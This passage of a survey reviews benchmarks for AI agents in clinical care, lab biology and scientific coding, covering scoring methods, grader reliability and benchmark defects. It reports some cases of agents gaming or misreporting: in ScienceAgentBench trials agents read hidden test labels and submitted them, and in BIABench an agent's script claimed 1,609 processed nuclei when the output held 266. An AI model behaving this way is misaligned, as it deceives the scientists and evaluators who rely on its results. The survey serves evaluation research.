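Better harnesses explain part of the rise. In the original harness, Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the required format in 54% of cases, a problem that newer tool-calling interfaces largely avoid. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached 91% with a revised harness. *Medmarks* (2026) explains that this harness also adds an instruction to the agent's memory after each failure, so some of the gain may come from lessons specific to the benchmark.

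A high score is also weak evidence that an agent can prescribe. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that only three of the 300 tasks require a medication order. Two of the ten task types concern medication, so if the types are equally common, there are 60 medication tasks, and in about 57 of them the right action is to order nothing. An agent that never prescribed anything could pass nearly all of them, a weakness similar to the one in τ-bench.

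Running each task only once also hides how much an agent's orders vary. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran two small open-weight models five times on each of 50 tasks. With a setting that makes output more random, Llama 3.1 8B placed an order at least once on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs and none in others. On 28, it changed a value, a dose or the substance to be measured. The benchmark failed every run on 22 of the 43 tasks, so the score showed none of this variation. The real server would also have rejected some orders that the harness reported as successful. Stronger models may vary much less, but the harness would still report such orders to them as successful.

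### Checking the record afterwards

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent's orders change the patient's record and then checks the result. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the record. The 100 tasks come from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice electronically. The agent has to gather data from several visits, decide what to do, place the orders and write a note. Each task takes 27 tool calls on average.

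Tasks have six or seven checkpoints on average. To check a prescription, a program searches the record for the right drug, dose and frequency. Model graders score most of the reasoning and the notes, and some checkpoints use both methods. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint.

GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. It scored 89.4% on MedAgentBench. The number of steps could explain most of this gap, since an agent with an independent 89% chance of passing each of 6.7 checkpoints would complete 46% of the tasks (0.89^6.7). The chances are not actually independent, because an early mistake often makes the note wrong too.

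About half of the failed checkpoints tested clinical reasoning. The two best models rarely reached a wrong conclusion. More often they left out a detail, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When an agent failed to place an order, it had often described the order correctly in the note, so a grader that read only the note would have missed the error.

### Diagnosis with information on request

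Besides reading patients' records, doctors have to decide what to ask and which tests to order. An exam question removes those decisions by listing the relevant findings.

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) turns exam questions, hospital records and published cases into simulated consultations. The model being tested plays the doctor. Other models play the patient, supply test results, and compare the final diagnosis with the reference answer. The model playing the patient receives only the symptoms and history.

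When allowed up to 20 questions and tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly diagnosed 62.1% of the exam-based cases and GPT-4 diagnosed 51.6%. With a limit of ten, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 25%. Models' scores on the original exam questions only weakly predicted their accuracy in the consultations. The model playing the simulated patient also affected the result. GPT-4 scored 52% with another copy of GPT-4 as the patient and 46% with Mixtral.

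In July 2026 Chen and colleagues, using a different harness and a mix of case sets, reported scores of 79.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 68.4% for GPT-5.5. The two models scored almost the same on exam-based cases (84.1% and 83.2%), but 60.8% and 35.8% on an extended set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Chen and colleagues found that the main failure was settling on a diagnosis before finishing the tests.

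#### Microsoft's gatekeeper

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built Microsoft's benchmark from 304 difficult cases published in the same journal. A human or AI doctor starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

A *gatekeeper* model, OpenAI's o4-mini, holds the full case file and reveals only what a question or test would reveal in a clinic. It refuses vague requests and does not interpret results. In early trials, when a doctor ordered a test that was missing from the published case, the gatekeeper replied "Not Available", which hinted that the doctor was pursuing the wrong line of inquiry. It now makes up a result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, but none revealed the diagnosis.

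Charging for tests discourages the doctor from ordering all of them. Each visit costs $300 regardless of how many questions the doctor asks, and test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 price list. In one case, a hospital patient in alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. Microsoft's own harness, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of five doctors. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

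Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 5 means the diagnosis matches the published one or is more specific, and a 4 means a minor detail is missing. Both count as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. A 3 counts as incorrect because the error would change the tests or the outlook. Physicians also graded 56 diagnoses by MAI-DxO and 56 by human doctors. They agreed well with the grader (kappa was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'). In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the grader had been too strict.

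| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI scores cover all 304. This difference probably does not favour the AI systems, because they tended to do better on the recent cases.

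#### Was the comparison with physicians fair?

All 21 physicians were generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience, and the best scored 41%. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, AI models or other online medical sources. This setup is open to objection because doctors normally look things up, consult colleagues and refer difficult cases to specialists.

Nori and colleagues reply that the cases are online, so a search could have found the answer, and that some search engines now show AI-written summaries. They acknowledge that the comparison is only a first approximation and ask whether it would be fairer to compare the AI with a whole hospital team.

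Their reply justifies blocking web searches, but not the absence of colleagues or textbooks. They also asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry. The physicians averaged 11.8 minutes per case. The results are therefore good evidence that these systems beat unaided generalists on rare and difficult cases, but they do not show how the systems compare with specialists. Every patient in the benchmark is also seriously ill, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

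*Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, October 2026) reported that a new Microsoft tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, compared with four times in 2025. The ratio depends heavily on the physicians' score, so a lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the new tool is worse. A perfect system would be five times as accurate as physicians who get 20% of cases right, but only 2.5 times as accurate as physicians who get 40% right.

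### Advice scored by physicians' rubrics

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests written advice. It has 5,000 health conversations in 49 languages and about 48,000 scoring criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The model reads a conversation and writes the next reply, but has no tools or patient record and places no orders, so HealthBench tests conversation more than agentic work.

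HealthBench rubrics can subtract points, unlike the published LifeSciBench rubrics. If a reply earns 14 of 20 possible points but includes dangerous advice worth −8, its score falls from 70% to 30%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, and about 30% of the criteria it applied described content to avoid.

Negative criteria catch only the errors that the physicians anticipated. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested this by adding false statements to answers from o3 and grading both versions with the HealthBench rubrics. With each of three grading models, the most common result was a tie between the two versions. The three models gave the same result for only 37.7% of the pairs.

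#### Physicians also disagree

For HealthBench, OpenAI published the kind of grader check that LifeSciBench lacks. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed HealthBench's 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the reply-criterion pairs.

HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' judgements. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested another grader, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, while physicians scored 0.672 against each other. Both models score much higher than a grader that accepts everything (about 0.44), and they agree with a physician about as well as another physician does, though physicians agree with each other only modestly.

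Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strictly physicians grade account for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Most of the variation depends on the particular case. Physicians agreed on clearly good and bad replies but disagreed on borderline ones. Missing information or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while true medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. More complete cases might therefore reduce disagreement, although missing information and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation.

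#### Real questions from clinicians

HealthBench Professional, released in 2026, uses real conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. Chen and colleagues reported that Cura 1T scored 66.2%, up from 50.3% for the model they trained it from. The original model lost most of its points by leaving out required content rather than saying something the rubric penalised.

One question asks for the current US billing code for sciatica. The complete code is M54.30 when the patient's notes do not specify a side. A version of the model that answered M54.3, the broader category, scored zero.

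### Scoring harm directly

HealthBench combines helpful and harmful content in one score. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often a recommendation could hurt a patient. Its benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 cases drawn from questions that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, plus ten variants of each case. The current version covers models from as late as mid-2026.

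The rubrics list 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, based on whether its benefits outweigh its harms.

| Rating | What counts as an error | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the action out | Severe |
| 8 | Leaving the action out | Moderate |
| 7 | Leaving the action out | Mild |
| 4 to 6 | Neither | None |
| 3 | Recommending the action | Mild |
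| 2 | Recommending the action | Moderate |
| 1 | Recommending the action | Severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. In a simplified example of an uncomplicated urinary tract infection, a good plan includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back, while opioids or an unnecessary scan would be errors. The physicians could also mark actions as equivalent, so a model can recommend any one of several suitable antibiotics.

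Among the main systems tested, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. Omissions caused more than 80% of the severe errors, and a test that scored only dangerous advice would have missed these omissions. Clinical tools that search medical sources before answering did better than general-purpose models.

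The rates are calculated as if a doctor followed the advice exactly and added nothing. The model grader also often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it, and many of the omissions concern counselling or follow-up that a doctor might arrange anyway. The grader still seems reliable, since its agreement with physicians (a kappa of 0.80) was slightly higher than the physicians' agreement with each other (0.78).

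Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 US generalists, who wrote plans for some cases with conventional resources, some with GPT-5.4, and some with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their scores, but they still did worse than the leading models alone. They often left out the AI's good suggestions. This comparison avoids the main objection to Microsoft's study, since the physicians without AI could use their usual references. It may still favour the models somewhat, because physicians built the rubrics from actions that eight language models had proposed.

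*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) replaces the physicians' annotations with those of a jury of language models, which must themselves be checked against physicians' judgments.

#### Good care depends on the place

Treatment guidelines, available drugs and billing codes differ between countries and sometimes between hospitals. MedAgentBench therefore gives the agent the hospital's codes and dosing rules in the prompt. Wu and colleagues had specialists from different institutions review each case and remove advice that applied only locally. The ratings still mostly reflect practice at academic medical centres, and a clinic without access to the same tests could reasonably choose another plan. *ClinConsensus* (2026) takes a more local approach, presenting a rubric benchmark for Chinese medical models and checking the benchmark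 against the judgements of two groups of physicians.

### Evidence from real clinics

Companies are already selling agents for this work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced agents that operate healthcare software. There is much less evidence on how such systems affect patients than on how they perform on benchmarks.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) evaluates an AI adviser in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 7.8% of the encounters included an actively harmful recommendation. The most common problems were recommending unsuitable drugs and omitting an important possible diagnosis. Clinicians followed the harmful advice at least partly in 59% of those encounters, or about 4.6% of all encounters. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

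A benchmark that scored only agreement with guidelines would have rated this system nearly perfect. The study also shows why the potential harm that NOHARM measures differs from actual harm. A clinician may correct part of the advice, or the patient may recover anyway.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues that benchmarks are especially weak evidence about triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Many benchmarks supply a complete patient history and penalise all errors equally. In a clinic, a frightened patient may mention only some of their symptoms, and sending home someone who is having a heart attack is much worse than examining a healthy person unnecessarily.

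*ClinGuard* (2026), which describes software for controlling what clinical agents may do, notes that commercial record systems broadly standardise how software reads records but restrict how it writes to them. An agent that can place orders in a benchmark may therefore be unable to place them in a particular hospital. A planned trial at Duke Health will test ClinGuard with live hospital data and real workflows.

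## Reading laboratory evidence and choosing the next experiment

Researchers in a wet lab, who handle cells, DNA and other physical samples, have to decide what a faint band or a crowded plate means and whether the experiment worked. A hospital record, by contrast, stores a potassium result as a number with a unit and a date. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* lists failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations as part of everyday lab work. Benchmarks built on published figures may miss this ambiguity, because scientists choose which images go into a paper.

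Much laboratory skill is also unwritten. *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* (Singhal) observes that a textbook can explain how the gene-editing method CRISPR works but cannot teach someone to fix an experiment in which the cells keep dying. Ideas are also slow to test. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can generate and check huge numbers of candidate solutions at almost no cost. A biomedical experiment takes time and money, and its result often settles only part of the question.

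### BioBasicsBench: gels, plates and instrument readings

OpenAI released BioBasicsBench on 6 November 2026. OpenAI and Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, drew its 100 tasks from real experiments. The agent receives images of gels, bacterial colonies or cells, or readings from an instrument (DeepTech深科技, *AI科学家的最后一关*, 2026). It has to interpret them, find mistakes, and judge whether the evidence is strong enough for a conclusion.

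The score is the average share of the available points a model earned. GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7% with a setting that allows more reasoning per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.8%. These averages do not show how many tasks a model completed without a serious mistake.

One published failure involves colony PCR, a quick test of which bacterial colonies carry the intended piece of DNA. The results appear as bands on a gel. GPT-6 Astra correctly told two band patterns apart, but it mixed up which result each pattern indicated and recommended continuing with the wrong colony.

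In another task, the model counted colonies on a plate. It missed some colonies and marked empty spots as colonies, and its count was about 12% above the reference. Comparing totals understates the error because the two kinds of mistake partly offset each other. On a plate with 100 colonies, a model that missed 10 and marked 22 empty spots as colonies would report 112, an error of only 12% despite 32 mistakes.

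OpenAI cautions that the higher score does not make GPT-6 Astra's judgement reliable enough for the lab. It says the model could improve at reading images, checking controls and taking the details of the experiment into account.

### BIABench: from raw microscope images to a result

Analyzing microscope data often takes more than interpreting a single image. *BIABench* has 16 tasks from published studies. In each task, the agent gets the raw microscope data and has to produce the measurement that the study's conclusion depends on. One task requires it to follow every cell in an 800-frame film of dividing bacteria. The data total 13.9 GB, too much for a model to view directly, so the agent has to write code or operate imaging software.

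BixBench3 prescribes the method, but *BIABench* can let agents choose their own because the reference answer describes the specimen, and two sound methods should outline roughly the same cells. The researchers forbade agents to look up the source study but left internet access on. They checked the record of every run and found that agents had used the network only to download software and, in two runs, to read its documentation.

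Each run gets an *outcome score* from 0 to 1, which compares the output files with the study's own results, and a *process score*, for which a model grades the methods and quality checks against an expert-written rubric. According to 科技行者's *AI能自己做显微镜图像分析了吗？* (2026), the best agents scored 0.85 to 0.96 on three easy tasks with flat images, including counting cells. No agent scored above 0.19 on a task that follows the assembly of pores in the cell nucleus over time, and the best score for counting spots in three-dimensional images was 0.05.

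Scores often changed when an agent repeated a task. For 40% of agent-task pairs, the highest and lowest of three scores differed by more than 0.2. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 21% of the variation in scores, compared with 3% for the choice of agent. The agents' scores were much closer in their best runs than in their worst, so the agents seem to differ mainly in how often they fail.

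Detailed instructions from an imaging expert hardly changed the average score. They raised the score for tracking bacteria from 0.32 to 0.94 but lowered the score for counting cells from 0.83 to 0.42. Some of these changes may be due to chance, given how much scores vary between repeated runs.

In *BIABench*, how carefully an agent seemed to work was a poor guide to the quality of its results, so a scientist who judged an analysis that way, without a reference answer, could be misled. The correlation between process and outcome scores was only 0.29, and it fell to 0.09 without the runs that had failed almost completely. When a cell biologist reviewed 20 runs by hand, the correlation between the biologist's process scores and the outcome scores was −0.03. The biologist gave process scores of 0.74 to 0.82 to five runs with outcome scores below 0.1.

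One agent's script reported that it had processed 1,609 cell nuclei, but the delivered file covered only 266, and the agent ranked the experimental conditions in the wrong order. Another agent used a standard method and ranked the conditions correctly, but it undercounted the spots about thirtyfold because its detection threshold was too strict. It had never checked the threshold against the images.

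### LabBench: which experiment comes next?

Gamow Labs' LabBench, from September 2026, tests how well agents decide what to do next from the evidence, using 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agent gets the records that existed when the laboratory made its decision, but not the laboratory's interpretation or choice, and has to commit to a next step. Reilly and colleagues turned each decision into 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria, reworked tasks that a model solved too easily, and had biologists check the results.

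| Agent's model | Criteria met | 95% interval | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | 34–48% | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | 33–49% | 35 minutes |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% | 23–37% | 14 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% | 23–34% | 4.5 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 13–24% | 13 minutes |

Each agent attempted each task only once, so the results don't show whether an agent would make the same choice again. The two leading agents are tied.

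The agents were better at interpreting experiments than at choosing them. They met 47% of the criteria that required them to identify something, such as what a measurement represents, but only 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent met any of the 13 criteria on which experiment should come first. Of the 406 criteria, 182 were not met by any agent.

#### The one-sentence hint

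Reilly and colleagues checked whether the criteria that no agent met were unreasonable. They took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and retested GPT-6 Astra on them, adding one sentence to each prompt. Each sentence pointed to evidence the model already had, without giving the answer. GPT-6 Astra then made all five decisions as the laboratory had.

| Task | Score without the hint | Score with the hint |
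|---|---|---|
| Choose the next two experiments on a drug response | 20% | 75% |
| Review a model of how chromosomes fold | 23% | 64% |
| Assess RNA transcripts that might code for proteins | 50% | 82% |
| Compare evidence on DNA motifs across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Choose how to prepare DNA for sequencing | 35% | 40% |

In the drug-response task, four compounds kill cells, and one of them strongly activates the NF-κB signalling pathway within minutes. The records do not show whether this signal helps kill the cells or merely accompanies their death. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, but ranked it second. The hint read, "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander."

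GPT-6 Astra was run with hints only once per task, but its five successes are unlikely to be luck. If it had a 20% chance of making each decision correctly without help, it would get all five right about once in 3,000 tries (0.2⁵).

Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but do not reliably apply it. That is plausible for the sequencing task, in which all five agents preferred a sample with a larger main peak and ignored signs of uncut DNA visible in the same chart. But the drug-response hint supplies the principle for ranking the experiments, which is a large part of the decision, as well as directing attention to evidence. An agent that has already designed the right experiment and ranked it second needs little more than this principle to choose correctly.

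#### Is the laboratory's decision the right answer?

Using real decisions keeps the tasks close to actual research, and the question writer doesn't have to invent a correct answer. But the records cover only what happened after the laboratory made its choice, so they don't reveal whether another experiment would have settled the question sooner or more cheaply. The laboratory may also have chosen an experiment because the right machine was free or a colleague knew the technique. An agent without this information could lose points for a sensible choice.

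The hints show that a model can reach the laboratory's choice from the records, but not that this choice was the only good one. The uncut DNA is a reason for anyone to prefer the laboratory's sample, but the order of two worthwhile experiments is more debatable. Independent biologists could help settle this by making the same decisions without seeing what the laboratory did. Reilly and colleagues state in their announcement that human experts make such choices reliably, but they give no scores for those experts.

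Reworking the easy tasks may also have raised the share of questionable criteria, as selection for difficulty did in Humanity's Last Exam. Gamow Labs has a commercial interest in the result, since it offers to produce similar tasks for other companies.

Another approach is to compare the model's prediction with the actual result of an experiment. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an internal OpenAI test based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result will support the hypothesis. The correct answer does not depend on anyone's opinion of the best next step, and a web search should not find it because the results are unpublished. But predicting results is only part of choosing an experiment, since an experiment with a predictable outcome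 may not be worth running.

### BenchBench-Protocol: how scientists changed a method

Researchers often adapt a published procedure to their own samples and equipment. In LABBench2, models must find an error that an expert has planted in a protocol. To build *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead compared each published protocol with a version that a scientist had modified during real work, and used the differences to write a task and a weighted rubric. The benchmark has 149 tasks from 96 protocols in nine areas of biology, and includes only tasks that experts rated highly.

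Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 59.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 at 47.1% and the open-weight Kimi K3 at 45.7%. Singhal reports that models often gave advice that sounded sensible but ignored how experiments work in practice. They treated a measurement as a direct result without considering calibration, assumed a sample was pure despite visible signs that it wasn't, or missed a small change in physical technique that could ruin the experiment.

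The reference answers share a weakness with LabBench's. Singhal notes that scientists adjust protocols for different instruments and substitute reagents they already have, so a change may suit one laboratory without being better in general. The company used expert review to try to distinguish these adjustments from changes based on sound reasoning. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from users' requests to a scientific agent, says both projects give up a clean reference answer to stay closer to real work.

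Benchling, the company behind the benchmark, sells software to biotechnology companies. Singhal is its president, and the post announcing the results offers to help companies evaluate and improve their AI. Benchling therefore benefits if readers accept the post's main conclusion, that models need more training on real laboratory data. The failures the post describes may well be common, but the scores alone cannot show that such training would fix them. In October 2026, a companion benchmark, *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), extended the series to designing cloning experiments.

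### Scoring by physical experiment

Researchers can carry out what a model proposes and measure the result, rather than rely on a past decision. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a test with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 had to make a harmless molecular cloning procedure more efficient. Over several rounds, GPT-5 proposed changes, received the experimental results, and revised its proposals. The final procedure was 79 times as efficient as the original. The size of such a gain depends on the starting point, since a procedure that works poorly leaves more room for improvement.

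A larger experiment connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. *Using a GPT 5 driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost* concerns cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of cells instead of living ones. The test protein was a fluorescent one that laboratories commonly use as a standard. The measure of success was

cost per gram = cost of the reaction mixture / grams of protein produced.

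Measuring cost per gram of protein prevents the model from succeeding with a cheap mixture that makes little protein. If a new mixture costs 20% less but yields 40% less protein, the cost per gram rises by a third (0.8/0.6 = 1.33). According to DeepTech深科技, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and reduced the cost by about 40% compared with the best earlier result.

The measured saving is strong evidence that the whole system worked. It is weaker evidence of GPT-5's skill at choosing experiments, because a conventional optimisation program with 36,000 tests might also have found a cheaper mixture. *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) compared language models with such a program in a simulated greenhouse, where an agent has a year to find the best growing conditions. On 48 simulated sites, three low-cost models performed about as well as a standard grower's settings and clearly worse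 than a program using Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for choosing the next test. The models planted in two large batches, so nothing they measured during a season changed what they planted. Stronger models may do better, and the greenhouse is not a biology lab, but the result shows why a physical test needs a conventional method for comparison.

A measurement can also mislead. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, reports on a Google prototype that designs molecules to recognise the muscle protein myoglobin and tests them with a liquid-handling robot. The system appeared to have found a better molecule until it added controls, which showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. A score based only on the first reading would have counted this failure as a success. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Scientists still reviewed the designs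 and supervised the robot. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, states more generally that different tests are needed to check whether an instrument worked and whether a scientific claim is valid.

#### The same physical test for seven models

Those projects each tested one system, but AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE) gave seven models the same tasks in two automated laboratories, in Sydney and Singapore. In most tasks, a model has 12 rounds to find a recipe, for example a mixture of four to eight ingredients that matches a target colour. The laboratory makes each mixture and returns the measurement. DeepTech深科技 reports 4,079 physical experiments in harmless solution chemistry, which the organisers chose because it is cheap, quick and easy to repeat.

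| Test | Result across all models |
|---|---|
| Four-ingredient recipes in Sydney | 3 of 54 runs reached the strict target |
| Eight-ingredient recipes | None of 54 runs reached it |
| Hidden dispensing error partway through | 12 of 20 affected runs recovered |
| Dispensing increasingly thick resin | Success rate fell from 86.9% to 32.9% |

Models did much better in a simulated version of the laboratory, where GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimisation, compared with 16.46 on real equipment. Some of this gap may come from measurement noise, which can push a good recipe just outside a strict target. The site also seems to matter, since 15 runs reached the target in Singapore's version of the four-ingredient task. Scores from physical experiments therefore reflect the laboratory's equipment as well as the model.

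The dispensing error tested whether a model would notice that its equipment had changed. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and concluded that something had changed. But it kept mixing data from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi saw the same kind of mismatch, attributed it to noise and never recovered. Gemini had the best score for optimising recipes but did not recover in any of its three affected runs. A benchmark that scored only the best recipe, using equipment that worked correctly, would have missed this weakness.

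#### Using old records in place of new experiments

Physical tests are too slow and expensive for most benchmarks. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) reports that most of the benchmarks it reviews for repeated experimentation compute their measurements instead of taking them from physical experiments. Wan and Zhu (2026) try to make the simulation more realistic in *TwinLab-Bench*. Its 52 tasks cover the physical sciences, life sciences and engineering, and the tested agent designs its own experiments from more than 100 types of action. A second AI agent simulates the laboratory and bases its readings on real laboratory records. The tested agent's final report counts as correct if it agrees with a hidden answer from those records.

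A language model given only the task description would often make up readings that contradict the records, or answer the same request differently the second time. Wan and Zhu report that their simulated laboratory almost eliminates both problems. They also question the models without letting them run experiments, to find out which answers the models have already memorized. The simulation is weakest for unusual experiments that the original laboratory never ran, because the records contain no direct measurement to check the simulated reading against.

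## Chemistry, materials, physics and astronomy

Much research in physics, astronomy and materials science is done entirely on computers. A benchmark can run an agent's program or recompute a quantity and compare the numbers, which costs far less than a physical experiment. Someone still has to decide which number is correct and how close an answer must be.

### ScienceAgentBench: programs that must run

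*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns the code and data of 44 published papers into 102 tasks in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geography and psychology. The agent gets an instruction, a dataset and, in some tests, notes from an expert, and must write a complete Python program. The grader installs the packages the program needs, runs it, and checks that it saves a file under the right name. A second program, written for that task, then tests the file's contents.

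In one chemistry task, the agent must use ClinTox, a dataset of drugs, to build a model that predicts whether a drug is toxic and whether US regulators approved it.

1. The agent writes a program that turns each drug's structure into numbers and trains a model on them. The expert's notes recommend a particular way of doing this.
2. The program predicts both labels for a set of test drugs and saves the probabilities.
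3. The grader compares the predictions with the hidden labels and calculates the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5.
4. The agent passes if the result is at least 0.77.

Any method that reaches the threshold passes, even if the original paper didn't use it. Other tasks have stricter or looser criteria. A sleep study task requires three calculated times to match the reference closely, while a map of Toronto's fire stations passes if GPT-4o scores it at least 60.

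In early trials, some agents read the test labels and submitted them as predictions. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the labels with dummy values. Where they could, they also deleted five entries from each test set, so a memorized program that loads the public version of the data produces a file of the wrong length.

Nine graduate students prepared the tasks, and nine specialists judged whether they were realistic, wrote the notes and corrected the wording. Their review led to changes in 41 instructions and the removal of three tasks. The students then ran one another's programs and dropped one more task because its result was hard to reproduce.

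Some errors remained after all of this. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had language models compare each task's instruction, reference program and grader. They found 12 defects, which the benchmark's creators confirmed. One task required a list of drugs in SMILES, a text code for chemical structures, but its grader searched for names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction would have failed.

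At launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.4% of the tasks, or 34.3% with the experts' notes, and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 42.2%. An agent got credit if any of three attempts succeeded. Princeton University's *ScienceAgentBench* leaderboard counts single attempts, and its best entry is OpenAI's o3 with 33.3%. Another o3 entry scored 9.8%, presumably in a different harness. The newest models on the list date from August 2025, and Princeton has announced on its *HAL* site that it is pausing the addition of new models, so these scores don't show what agents can do now.

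Terminal-Bench-Science is more current, and its first release has 70 tasks from researchers' own work. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3%. Difficulty varies widely by field. According to Terminal-Bench, the second-best score at the August launch was 31.4% in the mathematical sciences but 14.8% in the engineering sciences.

### SciCode: when the tests are wrong

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests shorter pieces of code that need more theory. The benchmark has 80 problems from mathematics and the natural sciences, of which 65 count toward the score. Each problem is a series of steps. For each step, the model gets a function's name and inputs, a description of its output and, optionally, scientific background written by an expert. The model then writes the function, which may call functions from earlier steps.

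The grader runs the function on test inputs and compares the result x with a stored value y. A common rule accepts the result if

|x − y| ≤ a + r|y|,

where a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. If y is 200, a is 0 and r is 0.01, anything from 198 to 202 passes. A model solves a problem only if every step passes.

Scores on SciCode stopped rising in 2026, with the strongest models solving close to 60% of steps. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *SciCode-Verified* that flaws in the benchmark were largely responsible. They worked through all 65 problems and recorded 263 defects, 192 of which could make a correct solution fail. The prompts often didn't specify a choice that the stored answer depended on, such as the sign of a column in a matrix. One stored formula had a sign error. A simulation of the helium atom passed only if it drew the same random numbers as the reference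 program. Some tests required agreement to about 15 digits, although ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 and loses some to rounding.

Hu and colleagues corrected the benchmark and dropped one problem that had no unique answer. For helium, the new test accepts any mean energy within 0.05 hartree (the atomic unit of energy) of the known value. They then ran the same models on both versions.

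| Model | Problems solved, original | Problems solved, corrected | Steps passed, original | Steps passed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.4% | 92.2% | 58.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.3% | 90.6% | 55.7% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.2% | 87.5% | 57.5% | 97.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.4% | 81.2% | 59.2% | 89.5% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 26.6% | 79.7% | 51.9% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 21.9% | 76.6% | 60.3% | 89.2% |

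The problems average four or five steps, so one faulty test per problem is enough to keep every model's score near zero. The defects also distorted the ranking of the 12 models. Seed 2.1 Pro ranked first on the original problems but sixth on the corrected ones.

Stating a missing convention gives the model information, but usually information it could not have derived from physics. The audit's main weakness is that the team reviewed its own corrections, with no outside check.

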